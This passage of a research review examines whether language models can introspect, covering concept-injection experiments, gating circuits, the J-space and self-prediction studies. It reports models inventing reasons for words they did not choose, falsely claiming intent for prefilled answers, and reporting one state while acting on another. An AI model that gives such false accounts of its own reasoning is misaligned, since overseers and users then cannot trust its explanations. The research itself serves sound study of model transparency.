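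So the injection did not overwrite the text. However, the injected vector could supply the word directly, as in Lindsey's "love" example. The result also depended on wording, as the Opus models did substantially worse without the instruction "Answer immediately".

Another experiment tested whether Claude would introspect without being told to. Some systems let users write the beginning of a model's reply, which is called prefilling. Lindsey again asked Claude what word a sentence brought to mind, but prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread". He then asked whether Claude had meant to say that. Normally Claude apologised and called it an accident. When he injected the bread vector at the sentence, before the prefilled answer, Claude apologised much less often and claimed it had intended the word.

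Lindsey thinks the model compares the word with what it was earlier preparing to say, and two controls support this interpretation. Injecting a different concept did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the prefilled answer. Injection worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the network and had no effect at the layer that had worked best in the other experiments. Lindsey infers that models have several separate mechanisms for introspection rather than one general faculty.

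Another possible interpretation is that the injection made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" seemed a sensible answer when the model looked back. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, but a model could do that and still associate the sentence with bread. On either interpretation, the model's claim depended on its earlier activations and was false, since Lindsey had written the word. Claude also made up reasons why bread had come to mind, much as people defended photographs they had not chosen.

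Lindsey also tested whether models can control their activations. He told a model to write a sentence while thinking about aquariums, and measured how closely its activations matched the aquarium vector. The match was closer than when he told it not to think about aquariums, though in that case it was still often above the level for unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked almost as well as telling the model to do so. Just mentioning the word in a positive or negative sentence, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", made little or no difference.

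In Opus 4.1, the representation of aquariums disappeared by the final layer, but in the older Claude 3 models it lasted to the end. So a newer model can keep a topic active without the topic affecting the words it writes. Lindsey notes that this kind of control may not require introspection, since a model could use the same mechanism that lets it write about aquariums when asked.

### A general push towards "yes"

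Adding any large vector to a model's activations might make it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same concepts while asking 20 questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Opus 4.1 did not answer "yes" more often.

He also considered whether the model might claim to detect a thought about bread just because the injection makes it more likely to mention bread. In a variant of the prompt, he invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The model could then mention bread without claiming to detect a thought, but it still reported an injected thought in 18% of 50 trials.

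A much smaller model failed the first of these checks. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The study measured the model's preference between "YES" and "NO" in logits, the raw scores a model converts into probabilities. Without an injection, "YES" scored 3.96 below "NO". If these were the only two options, the model would choose "YES" about 2% of the time.

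At the strongest setting tested, injection raised the score for "YES" by 3.19 on questions about an injected thought. With a correction for the model's usual preference for "NO", this looked like 97.3% accuracy. But the same injection raised the score by 3.22 on factual questions with the answer "no". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999, so a general push towards "YES" explained all of the apparent detection. Even at the strongest setting, the average uncorrected score still favoured "NO" by 0.77.

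Hahami and colleagues then designed two tasks in which a push towards "yes" would not help. In one, they showed the model ten sentences, injected a concept at one of them, and asked which one. At the best setting the model was right 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In the other, they injected a concept at two sentences, more strongly at one than the other, and the model picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A reader's comment on *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes a similar test with five sentences, in which accuracy rose with model size.

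These results show that a model can use information about where an injection happened. They are weaker evidence that it represents its own states as such, because it might just pick the sentence with the strangest activations, as Singh and colleagues' alarm would. The successes also came almost entirely from injections in the first few of the model's 32 layers, and beyond about layer 10 the model did no better than chance. In the first few layers, the residual stream is still close to the vectors for the words themselves, so an injection there may be much like changing the words.

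Hahami and colleagues accept that larger models might differ, and evidence suggests they do. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's 20 questions on two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Even under injection, both models gave almost no wrong "yes" answers to most of the questions.

But those questions look nothing like the question about injected thoughts, so Lederman and Mahowald also wrote questions that resemble it more closely. For example, they told Qwen that on half of the trials Donald Trump would inject a thought into a cow's mind, and asked whether he was doing so.

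| Question put to Qwen during an injection | Where they injected | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | Layer 30, average of five strengths | 54% |
| Do you feel as though you have hands? | Layer 30, strength 6 | 29% |
| Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind? | Layer 30, strength 6 | 16% |
| Are you a human? | Average of all layers and strengths | 0.1% |

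Without an injection, Qwen always answered "no" to the question about the cow. So the injection pushes the model towards "yes", but mainly when the question has the same form as the original. At layer 30 this push is too small to explain all the detections, but at many other layers it may be large enough. At those layers, when Qwen received an injected concept and was asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought, it said "yes" about as often as it did about itself, although it had no evidence about the other model.

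At some early layers, Qwen reported injections in itself far more often than in the other model. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They later noticed that the prompt asking about the other model was much longer. When they asked about Qwen itself in an equally long prompt, Qwen also reported few injections, so prompt length could explain the gap. When both prompts were short, the gap was smaller but often remained. They no longer think the comparison settles the matter.

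The essay *Introspection or entropy?* compares the same two kinds of question in open-weight models but reaches a more negative conclusion. It finds that these models do not meet the conditions for distinguishing introspection from reports that merely correlate with an internal state.

### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald believe that the large models do detect injections, but notice only that something is unusual and then guess the concept. The researchers injected 821 concepts, in more than 60,000 trials with Qwen and 26,000 with Llama.

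| Model | Detected an injection (best layer) | Named the concept (best layer) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

These percentages exclude incoherent answers, which were common at high strengths, so they are not directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%. Sham trials were also few, and zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

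When Qwen named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (75%). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the injected concept was. If the models had partly recognised the concept, one would expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

Lindsey's results show some signs of the same thing. Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought when he added a random vector, which stands for no particular concept, though this took a larger vector and worked in only 9 of 100 trials. The negatives of concept vectors worked about as well as the originals, and the words the model claimed to notice in those trials, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no clear pattern. A version of Opus 4 that raised false alarms also often chose "apple".

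Three further experiments on the open models support a separation between detecting and naming:

- **A clue in the text.** Lederman and Mahowald made the model's scripted reply before the question "Bread" instead of "Ok". With this clue, correct naming in Qwen rose by up to 18 percentage points, and detection by up to 11. There were still no false alarms in sham trials, so the odd word alone did not make the models report an injection.
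- **Stopping early.** They ended the injection before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but at layers 50 and above the model mentioned the concept less often.
- **Timing.** Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's answer. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words for injections at layer 35, as if the continuing injection needed time to push the model away from "apple".

The separation is not complete. The clue also improved detection, though less than it improved naming. At layers 20 to 40, ending the injection early made no significant difference to how often the model mentioned the concept. That range includes the layers where the controls give the best evidence that Qwen really detects injections.

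"Apple" is also partly Qwen's default answer, since the model gives it a probability of 97% when asked simply to name a word. Qwen might therefore have some information about the concept that is too weak to override this default. Llama has no such default, so its "apple" answers remain unexplained. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, report that a smaller Qwen model's internal signals carried up to 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, where full identification would take about 3.2 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that injecting a concept makes the model more likely to say it anyway, so such information does not show that the model has recognised anything.

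Lindsey had already suggested that naming the injected concept was less surprising than detecting the injection, since models under injection tend to talk about the injected concept. To explain the detection, he proposed a mechanism that responds when activations differ from what would be expected in the context. This fits fairly well with Lederman and Mahowald's account, which they compare to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people have a real signal that something has happened but invent a story about what it was.

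Being unable to identify an influence is a serious limit on self-explanation. If a model's diagnosis depended on a suggestion, the patient needs to know what the suggestion was, and a warning that the model's state is unusual would not tell them.

### An injected thought or a strange prompt?

Lindsey's main experiment has only two kinds of trial, normal and injected. On every injected trial, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are both true, so a correct "yes" could mean either. Singh and colleagues separate the two with a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslight". They leave the activations alone and begin the prompt by telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept. This also puts the model in an unusual state, but through the prompt.

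When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could choose only between Lindsey's two answers, they reproduced the pattern he found, detecting many injections with very few false alarms. Llama did considerably better than Claude had, so if the test measured introspection, an openly available model from 2024 would have had more of it than Anthropic's best model of mid-2025. But Llama and Qwen also frequently reported an injected thought in gaslight trials.

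That mistake is partly forced, because neither available answer fits. A model that correctly detected a strange preoccupation might choose "injected thought" as the closer of the two. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama still could not tell the two kinds of interference apart and mostly chose injection for both. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two answers but also failed with three. With other wordings of the question too, every model that passed the two-answer test failed the three-answer one.

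Singh and colleagues conclude that passing Lindsey's test is not enough to show introspection, because a model with only a general sensitivity to anything irregular would also pass. They do not conclude that the models lack introspection, and they concede that a system could monitor its states without knowing where those states came from.

Failure on the gaslight trials is harder to interpret because the manipulation is visible in the prompt, so a model could answer correctly just by reading, without any introspection. A model that misses it may have misunderstood the task, in which case its failure is weak evidence of what it can detect internally. The failure is still a serious weakness in practice, because the influences users care about, such as a suggested diagnosis, nearly always reach the model through its text. A model that detects something odd and attributes it to an injection,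 when the cause is a sentence in its prompt, has given a false explanation.

Lindsey's experiment with sentences comes closest to an answer from Claude, since the models could report an injected word and still copy the sentence. But he asked for the word and the sentence in separate prompts and never asked where the word had come from. Outside researchers can't ask Claude that under injection, because only Anthropic can alter its activations.

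### A year of replications

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 4 December 2026) reviews a year of this research and repeats the main experiments on a wide range of models. It also tests rival explanations and examines how the results depend on a model's tendency to deny having mental states. Lindsey's comparison of Claude versions shows why this tendency matters. A model that has learned to say it has no thoughts will rarely report an injected one, even if it detects it, and training that weakens the denial can look like improved introspection.

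Shiller calls the results "fairly messy". He finds that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it, though he thinks no definite conclusion is possible yet. Outsiders cannot run these tests on the models most likely to introspect, which belong to the leading companies. He argues that, because similar behaviour in open models has other explanations, researchers with special access must now show that their models are different.

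His argument assumes that we should not expect current training methods to produce introspection. Someone who thought it a likely by-product would need less evidence. But placing the burden on the companies is reasonable even without that assumption, because only they can run the missing tests. Lindsey's questions about breathing underwater rule out only the crudest push towards answering "yes". Anthropic could also ask Claude about the cow, about another model and about a misleading prompt, with enough sham trials to measure a false-alarm rate of 1% or less.

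## How an internal state reaches, or fails to reach, the model's report

When researchers alter a model's activations and the model reports no change, the alteration may have left no trace by the time the model answers, or a trace may remain but not affect the answer. The reply is the same in both cases, so to tell which occurred, researchers have to examine what happens inside the model between the altered activation and the first word of the answer.

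### A trace that does not reach the answer

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, gave ordinary test questions, from arithmetic to coding, to eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters and altered part of each model's computation as it answered. Ferrara set activations to zero, rescaled them, added noise to them or replaced them with others, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. In over 78,000 measurements, no model's answers reliably distinguished altered trials from sham ones.

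The most precise result comes from 11,216 pairs of trials on two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, where the AUROC was about 0.5007. Ferrara calculated that any advantage over guessing consistent with these data is less than 0.15 percentage points, or an AUROC below 0.5015. The test of all eight models together has only 508 pairs, with a pooled d′ of zero and a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.04. In that smaller test, Qwen2.5-7B reported no change on every trial, while Mistral reported a change on 95% of altered trials and 90% of sham ones.

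The alterations did leave a clear trace. Ferrara trained probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to distinguish altered runs from normal ones. On new examples, the probes were 95.8% accurate for Qwen and 75% accurate for Mistral, where guessing would give 50%. A few layers later, the probes made no errors on 48 examples, and for Mistral this was still true at the last layer.

Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the model's words. But the probes had an advantage because he trained them on labelled examples of altered and normal activations, while the models had no such examples. A trace that a probe can find may also have no role in the computation, as with the brightness signals in Jonas and Kording's chip.

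A model can learn to detect alterations to its internal state. Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 400 random alterations. The copy then correctly classified all 100 trials with new alterations and all 100 sham trials, which also shows that a model can pass his test. But the new alterations were of the same type and at the same layer as those in training, so the copy may have learned to recognise only that type.

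The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B always answered "no", but its stated confidence in that answer averaged 0.62 on altered trials and 0.86 on sham trials. Using this confidence to tell altered trials from sham trials gave an AUROC of 0.647. This was the strongest result among eight models, and picking the best of eight exaggerates it somewhat. Disrupted activations might also make a model give lower numbers about anything, which could explain the drop. Ferrara calls this kind of effect first-order leakage, in which a change shifts the report without any part of the model having read the change.

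### A "yes" that fades before the output

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a stronger hidden signal in the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose wording they had fixed in advance. Then they removed the injection and asked the model about it, so the model could detect it only through the keys and values that attention had stored from the first exchange.

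The experiment measured the probability that the model gave to "yes" as its next word, rather than collecting written answers. With a plain description of the experiment, this probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Somebody who sampled 1,000 answers under each condition would expect two "yes" answers without an injection and three with one, and would probably conclude that the model noticed nothing.

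The logit lens, by contrast, showed a preference for "yes" under injection. It appeared around layer 48 of the model's 64 layers and came close to 100% around layer 60, before falling sharply in the last two or three. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities, or that such claims are rare in the text it learned from, but they tested neither explanation. The logit lens also reads an unfinished computation, so a "yes" at layer 60 may not be an answer that later layers reverse.

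They then added a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer can use its earlier states and quoted the summary of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and was still only 0.8% without one. Other results count against the explanation that the model did better because it now had accurate information about itself. Combining the same document with a false claim that the researchers had retrained the model's weights worked even better than the document alone. So did replacing the document with a page of meaningless Latin filler and asking whether some concept seemed "particularly salient".

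The document's effect also differed between models. The table gives the average of the hit rate and the share of correct "no" answers, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Llama did worse because the document led it to answer "yes" almost every time, even when the correct answer was "no" (a false-alarm rate of 97%). A prompt that encourages introspection can therefore reveal a real signal in one model and produce false reports in another.

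A general push towards "yes" explains only part of the Qwen-32B result. Injection hardly changed the model's answers to factual questions with obvious answers, but it raised "yes" answers by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The model could also pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine better than chance, even though the order of the list kept changing. But its success varied by concept. With the explanatory document in the prompt, it chose "programming" in 43% of all trials, including nearly every trial where that was correct, and almost never chose "cats" or "bread".

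### Why the two studies disagree

The most likely explanation is that the researchers changed different things. Ferrara mostly removed, rescaled or scrambled activations, whereas Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added patterns that represent concepts. If they had added only noise, their results would have looked much like Ferrara's. Random noise of the same size as their concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for the vectors themselves.

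How answers are counted also matters. Ferrara had the models always write their most likely answer. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 39.9% on every injected trial, this method would record "no" every time. The 39.9% is an average, and some concepts would have passed 50%, but much of the effect would still have disappeared. Ferrara also used a fixed set of instructions, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost nothing either when they used their plainest prompt.

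Size may have contributed too, because all of Ferrara's models were less than half as large as Qwen-32B. But size can't be the whole explanation, since Hahami and colleagues found that an 8-billion-weight model could locate injected concepts fairly well. A direct comparison would apply the two kinds of alteration to the same model and record both its answers and the probabilities behind them.

Until someone does this, Ferrara's result is best read as a tight limit on what these models report about these alterations when asked in this way. His broader claim that current open-weight models cannot introspect goes beyond what his experiments show. He acknowledges that they do not rule out introspection elsewhere in the network or in larger models.

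### A default "no" that an injection has to switch off

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how a detected injection changes the answer in Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 62 layers. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 and used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders and describe what an MLP does in terms of features. They found two groups of features that work against each other.

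The first group, called gates, promotes the answer "no" and is most active when nothing unusual has happened. The second group, called evidence carriers, becomes more active the further an injection pushes the activations in some particular direction. Evidence carriers suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes".

A much simplified gate shows why the model needs both. Suppose one evidence carrier measures a push in one direction, and another measures a push in the opposite direction:

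gate = 10 − 2 × (first carrier) − 2 × (second carrier)

Without an injection, both carriers are at 0 and the gate is at 10. A push of 4 in either direction raises one of the carriers to 4 and lowers the gate to 2. Neither carrier alone could lower the gate for both directions, because each responds to only one. The real network has hundreds of thousands of candidate carriers. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the injected concept is granite, and others to words of surprise.

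Macar and colleagues tested the circuit by changing its parts. Resetting the top 200 gates to their normal activity during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from an injection run into a normal run, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the main gate's activity. No small set of carriers was essential, which suggests that the model adds up many weak signals.

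Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors, then injected the opposite of that difference. Both injections triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs. This makes a simple bias towards "yes" less plausible, because a vector and its opposite could not both trigger detection if it depended only on how far an injection pushed the activations along a single "yes" direction.

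The circuit was weak or absent before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The earlier version of Gemma reported detecting a thought on about 42% of sham trials and about as often on injected ones. Another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, has released versions from each stage of its training. Its answers differed between the two kinds of trial only after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Training it on the better answers alone did not have this effect, and no particular subject in the training data was necessary. Macar and colleagues do not know why comparing answers matters so much. But the result weakens Shiller's assumption that we should not expect current training methods to produce introspection, at least if reliably reporting an injection counts as a step towards it.

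Post-training also seems to suppress models' reports of their internal states. Other researchers had found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Macar and colleagues suspected that learning to refuse also teaches models to deny having thoughts. When they removed the refusal direction from Gemma, detection of fairly weak injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

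This large change in the model's reports may not reflect a large change in what it can tell apart. The new rates give a d′ of about 1.8. The original d′ depends heavily on how close to zero the false-alarm rate was. If it was 0.1%, the original d′ was already about 1.9, and removing the refusal direction only lowered the model's threshold for saying "yes". If it was 0.5%, d′ rose from about 1.3. Either way, the original model could detect much more than its answers showed. The gates kept working without the refusal direction, so the two are not the same thing.

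Naming the concept depends on different parts of the network than detecting it does. When Macar and colleagues started the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, the model named the right concept in 57.7% of trials. Returning the gates to normal lowered this only to 46.2%. This gives a physical basis for the separation that Lederman and Mahowald inferred from the models' answers.

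### Whether something changed, and where

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, by Zou and colleagues, tests whether a model can locate an injected concept. The model sees ten numbered words, with a concept injected at one of them or at none, and must answer with that word's number or with "none". The researchers score only the first token, so the model can't get a clue from its own answer. The results below are averages over six ways of labelling the words, and guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

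| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

These are impressive results for small models, but they describe favourable cases. Zou and colleagues searched each model's vocabulary for the 300 concepts that worked best and tested 100 of those. The results also depended on the labels. When the digits were in random order, Llama reported a change in 26 of 30 prompts where there was none. The researchers also injected at the first layer in Llama and Gemma and at the fourth in Qwen, where an activation still closely resembles the word itself. In a control test, however, putting the concept word in the list did not give the same result.

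To find out how the models do this, Zou and colleagues studied attention heads, the units within an attention module that each determine which earlier positions the model reads. In each model, a group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, at most 4.2% of the total, affects whether the model reports a change at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which position it names. After an injection, the router heads attend more to the token just after the altered word.

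The most informative experiment started from a normal run and copied in the gate heads' output from an injection at one position and the router heads' output from an injection at another. For example, with gate output from position 2 and router output from position 7, the model should answer 7. Across the three models, the answer matched the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. In another experiment, restoring the gate heads' normal output made the models answer "none" much more often, even when the router heads still carried the location.

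Zou and colleagues compared concepts that the models located well with concepts they located poorly. The main change that an injection made to the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for the well-located concepts, but the gate heads' queries, which determine what a head attends to, picked up that change 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly. The size of the change was therefore not the main reason why the models located some concepts better than others. A model can miss a large change if its heads' queries are not sensitive to that kind of change.

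Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head made much difference and that MLPs contributed most. The two studies' results probably differ because their tasks do. Only attention can carry information from one of the ten words to the position where the model answers. If the injection continues while the model answers, as in Lindsey's method, the altered state is already present at that position. The circuits may also vary between models, so neither study has found a universal mechanism for self-report.

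### The small part of the activity that a model can put into words

These circuits concern artificial changes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) examines which of a model's ordinary internal states it can talk about, mainly in Claude models. It identifies a small set of patterns called the J-space. The name comes from the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly.

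Their tool, the Jacobian lens, looks for patterns that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later in the text. They measure how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, and then average over many positions and 1,000 texts:

J = average of (change in final layer / change in this layer)

Multiplying the residual stream by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. J is averaged over texts because a pattern can affect a word by accident in one text. Suppose one pattern raises the score for "bread" by 3, 1 and 2 in three texts, and another changes it by 6, −3 and −3. The first has an average effect of 2 and the second of 0, so only the first counts as making the model generally ready to output "bread".

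The J-space consists of combinations of a few such patterns at a time. According to Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space holds a few dozen concepts at once and makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

The researchers checked that the patterns affect what the model does. When Claude had silently chosen a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" before Claude answered. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "Rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. Such patterns also affected its reasoning. Claude normally answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answered 6 after the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", although neither word appeared in the question or the answer.

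Most of the model's work doesn't need the J-space. When the researchers removed its contents, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The researchers also gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

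So Claude could act on one piece of information while reporting another. If a user's suggestion affected a diagnosis only through processing outside the J-space, the model might have no ready way to mention it. This limit may also help explain Claude's false account of adding 36 and 59, though nobody has tested that explanation. When Claude did a sum in its head in the new experiments, the intermediate results appeared in the J-space. The procedure that produces such results may not appear there, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people could report intermediate results but not the processes that produced them.

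The boundary is also less sharp than a figure of one tenth suggests. The basic lens finds only concepts that fit into a single token, so it misses some things that a model could describe in a phrase. The researchers defined the J-space by looking for patterns that lead to words, so we would expect the model to be able to report them. It is more informative that the model also reasons with them. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Lindsey before Anthropic's paper appeared, during which the paper changed partly in response to their questions.

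The J-space exists before post-training, whereas Gemma acquired most of its gating circuit during post-training. If Claude also acquired its gating circuit then, a model may have states it can put into words well before it can reliably judge whether one of them is out of place.

### Is any of this second-order computation?

Zou and colleagues make the most direct case that it is. They argue that if an injection only turned into a position label, supplying the location to the router heads should be enough to produce a report. Since the gate heads can still prevent one, the model seems to process information about its state before either reporting it or not. They also found that random vectors of the same size led to almost no correct answers, which suggests the models do more than detect any large disturbance.

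Neither argument is decisive. A fire panel could have one circuit that rings a bell if any sensor is hot and another that lights up the number of the room. Disconnecting the bell would not affect the room number, and swapping the wires to the lights would change which number lights up without affecting the bell. The panel would have separate parts for detecting a fire and locating it, but it would not represent its own states as its own. The comparison with random vectors is also uneven, because the researchers selected concepts that worked well but did not select the random vectors.

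Macar and colleagues' circuit has the same limitation. The report depends on internal evidence in a fairly complex way, more so than in Singh and colleagues' simple alarm. But Gemma-3-27B is also one of the models that failed Singh and colleagues' three-answer test, which required telling an injection from a misleading prompt. The circuit may respond to anything that looks out of place, wherever it came from.

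Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say that their results do not require second-order monitoring. An injected concept could persist in the stored keys and values until the model reads it to answer the question, as it would read any other information. They also note that a misleading prompt changes activations too, so a model that confuses it with an injection may be wrong only about what caused the change.

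The soccer experiment is even weaker evidence, because replacing a pattern for "Soccer" with one for "Rugby" could supply the new word directly, as in Lindsey's example of "love". The most suggestive observation from the J-space is that when Claude was told not to think about something and the forbidden concept appeared anyway, "damn" and "failure" often appeared with it. These words seem to be about the model's own lapse, but they could also be an association learned from stories about people who try not to think of something and fail. Researchers could test this by removing "damn" and "failure" while leaving the forbidden concept in place, then asking Claude whether it had avoided the thought. If Claude became worse at admitting the lapse, those patterns would be helping the model monitor itself.

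## Comparing a model's self-knowledge with an outside observer's

Researchers can also test self-knowledge without altering a model's activations. They ask the model a question about itself, have an outside observer answer the same question, and compare the answers. The observer may be another model, a small classifier, or a person who can run the model as often as they like. Nisbett and Wilson proposed this standard for people, requiring a person's report about themselves to be more accurate than an observer's.

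### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models can predict their own answers. For example, they might ask a model to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and record its answer, say "Togo". In a separate conversation, they would ask it to suppose it had received that question and to name the second character of its response. The correct answer is "o". They ask about a property of the response because a model asked for the whole response could ignore the word "suppose" and continue the list. They also ask whether the model would give an even number, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money. The model must answer without writing out any reasoning.

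Without training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of task that were not in the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

A model could improve in this way just by learning general patterns from the examples. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour.

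| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behavior better than the other could, so the gap cannot be due to one of them being more capable. More examples would probably not have closed it, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000. But GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

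The models also learned to predict more accurately how likely their different answers were, even though their training examples recorded only the most likely answer. For example, if a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second character of its answer is "a". After Llama was trained on its own behaviour, the average error in its predicted probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7, compared with 21.3 after training on another model's behaviour.

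Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any new training in predicting itself. This also changed its answers to other questions. On questions where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If it had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions should have kept matching the old behaviour.

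### A model that may simply run itself

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", a model's earlier layers might arrive at "Fuji", as they would when completing the sentence, and later layers might then pick out its second letter, "u". This would explain why the models failed when a prediction seemed to require a longer simulation, such as naming the main character of a story they would write. They also could not tell whether an opinion in the prompt would bias their answer, the kind of prediction the patient with acid reflux would need.

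Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation involves privileged access but deny that it requires second-order computation. A reader commenting on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a forum post about the work, similarly objects that putting a question in hypothetical form is closer to rephrasing it than to testing introspection. The objection seems largely right. A model asked for the second letter of the capital of France must also find "Paris" before answering "a", and nobody would call that introspection. The hypothetical question differs mainly in that its first step depends on the model's own tendencies rather than on a fact about the world.

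An observer can also run Llama on the original question, with random sampling turned off, and read the second character from its answer. This method is almost always right, while Llama's own prediction is right less than half the time. Song, Lederman and colleagues compare a self-report with any method that requires no more computation from an outsider, and by that standard Llama has no privileged access here. Yet they cite Binder's result as evidence of privileged access. It counts as evidence only if the observer may learn from examples of the model's behaviour but may not run the model. Self-prediction would be most useful where running the model is slow or dangerous, as with a long task, but the models were worst at predicting long outputs.

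The same forum comment uses an analogy from statistics to raise another problem. Suppose someone splits a dataset at random, then fits a linear and a logistic regression to each half. The two linear models will probably resemble each other more than either resembles a logistic one. It would be odd to conclude that linear regression is introspective because a linear model best predicts another linear model. Similarly, Llama may predict Llama well because the predicting system is so like the one it predicts.

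### Observers that are nearly identical to the model

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tried to distinguish self-knowledge from similarity between models. They studied 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights. Some were nearly identical, such as versions of the same OLMo model trained from different random seeds. If a model has privileged access to its own internal state, its reports should match that state better than they match the state of a nearly identical model.

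They took the internal state to be the probability that a model gives to a sentence, which researchers can read directly. Their test sentences came in pairs that differ in one feature, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other not, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model's direct preference is

direct preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

With natural logarithms, a difference of 3 means the model assigns the first sentence about 20 times the probability of the second. The study also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it preferred one answer. It then correlated each model's stated preferences with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model.

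All the models did better than chance at picking the grammatical sentence by either method, so they could do the task. But the preferences a model stated agreed only weakly with those measured directly from its probabilities, with correlations that never exceeded 0.25 even within a single model. A model's answers fitted its own probabilities no better than those of a near-twin or another model in the same family. After adjustment for the similarity between models, the correlation was about 0.05 lower when a model was paired with itself than when it was paired with a more distant relative or an unrelated model. A second experiment, in which the models chose the next word in a text, also found no advantage for a model paired with itself, even with nonsense sentences and random words that had no correct continuation.

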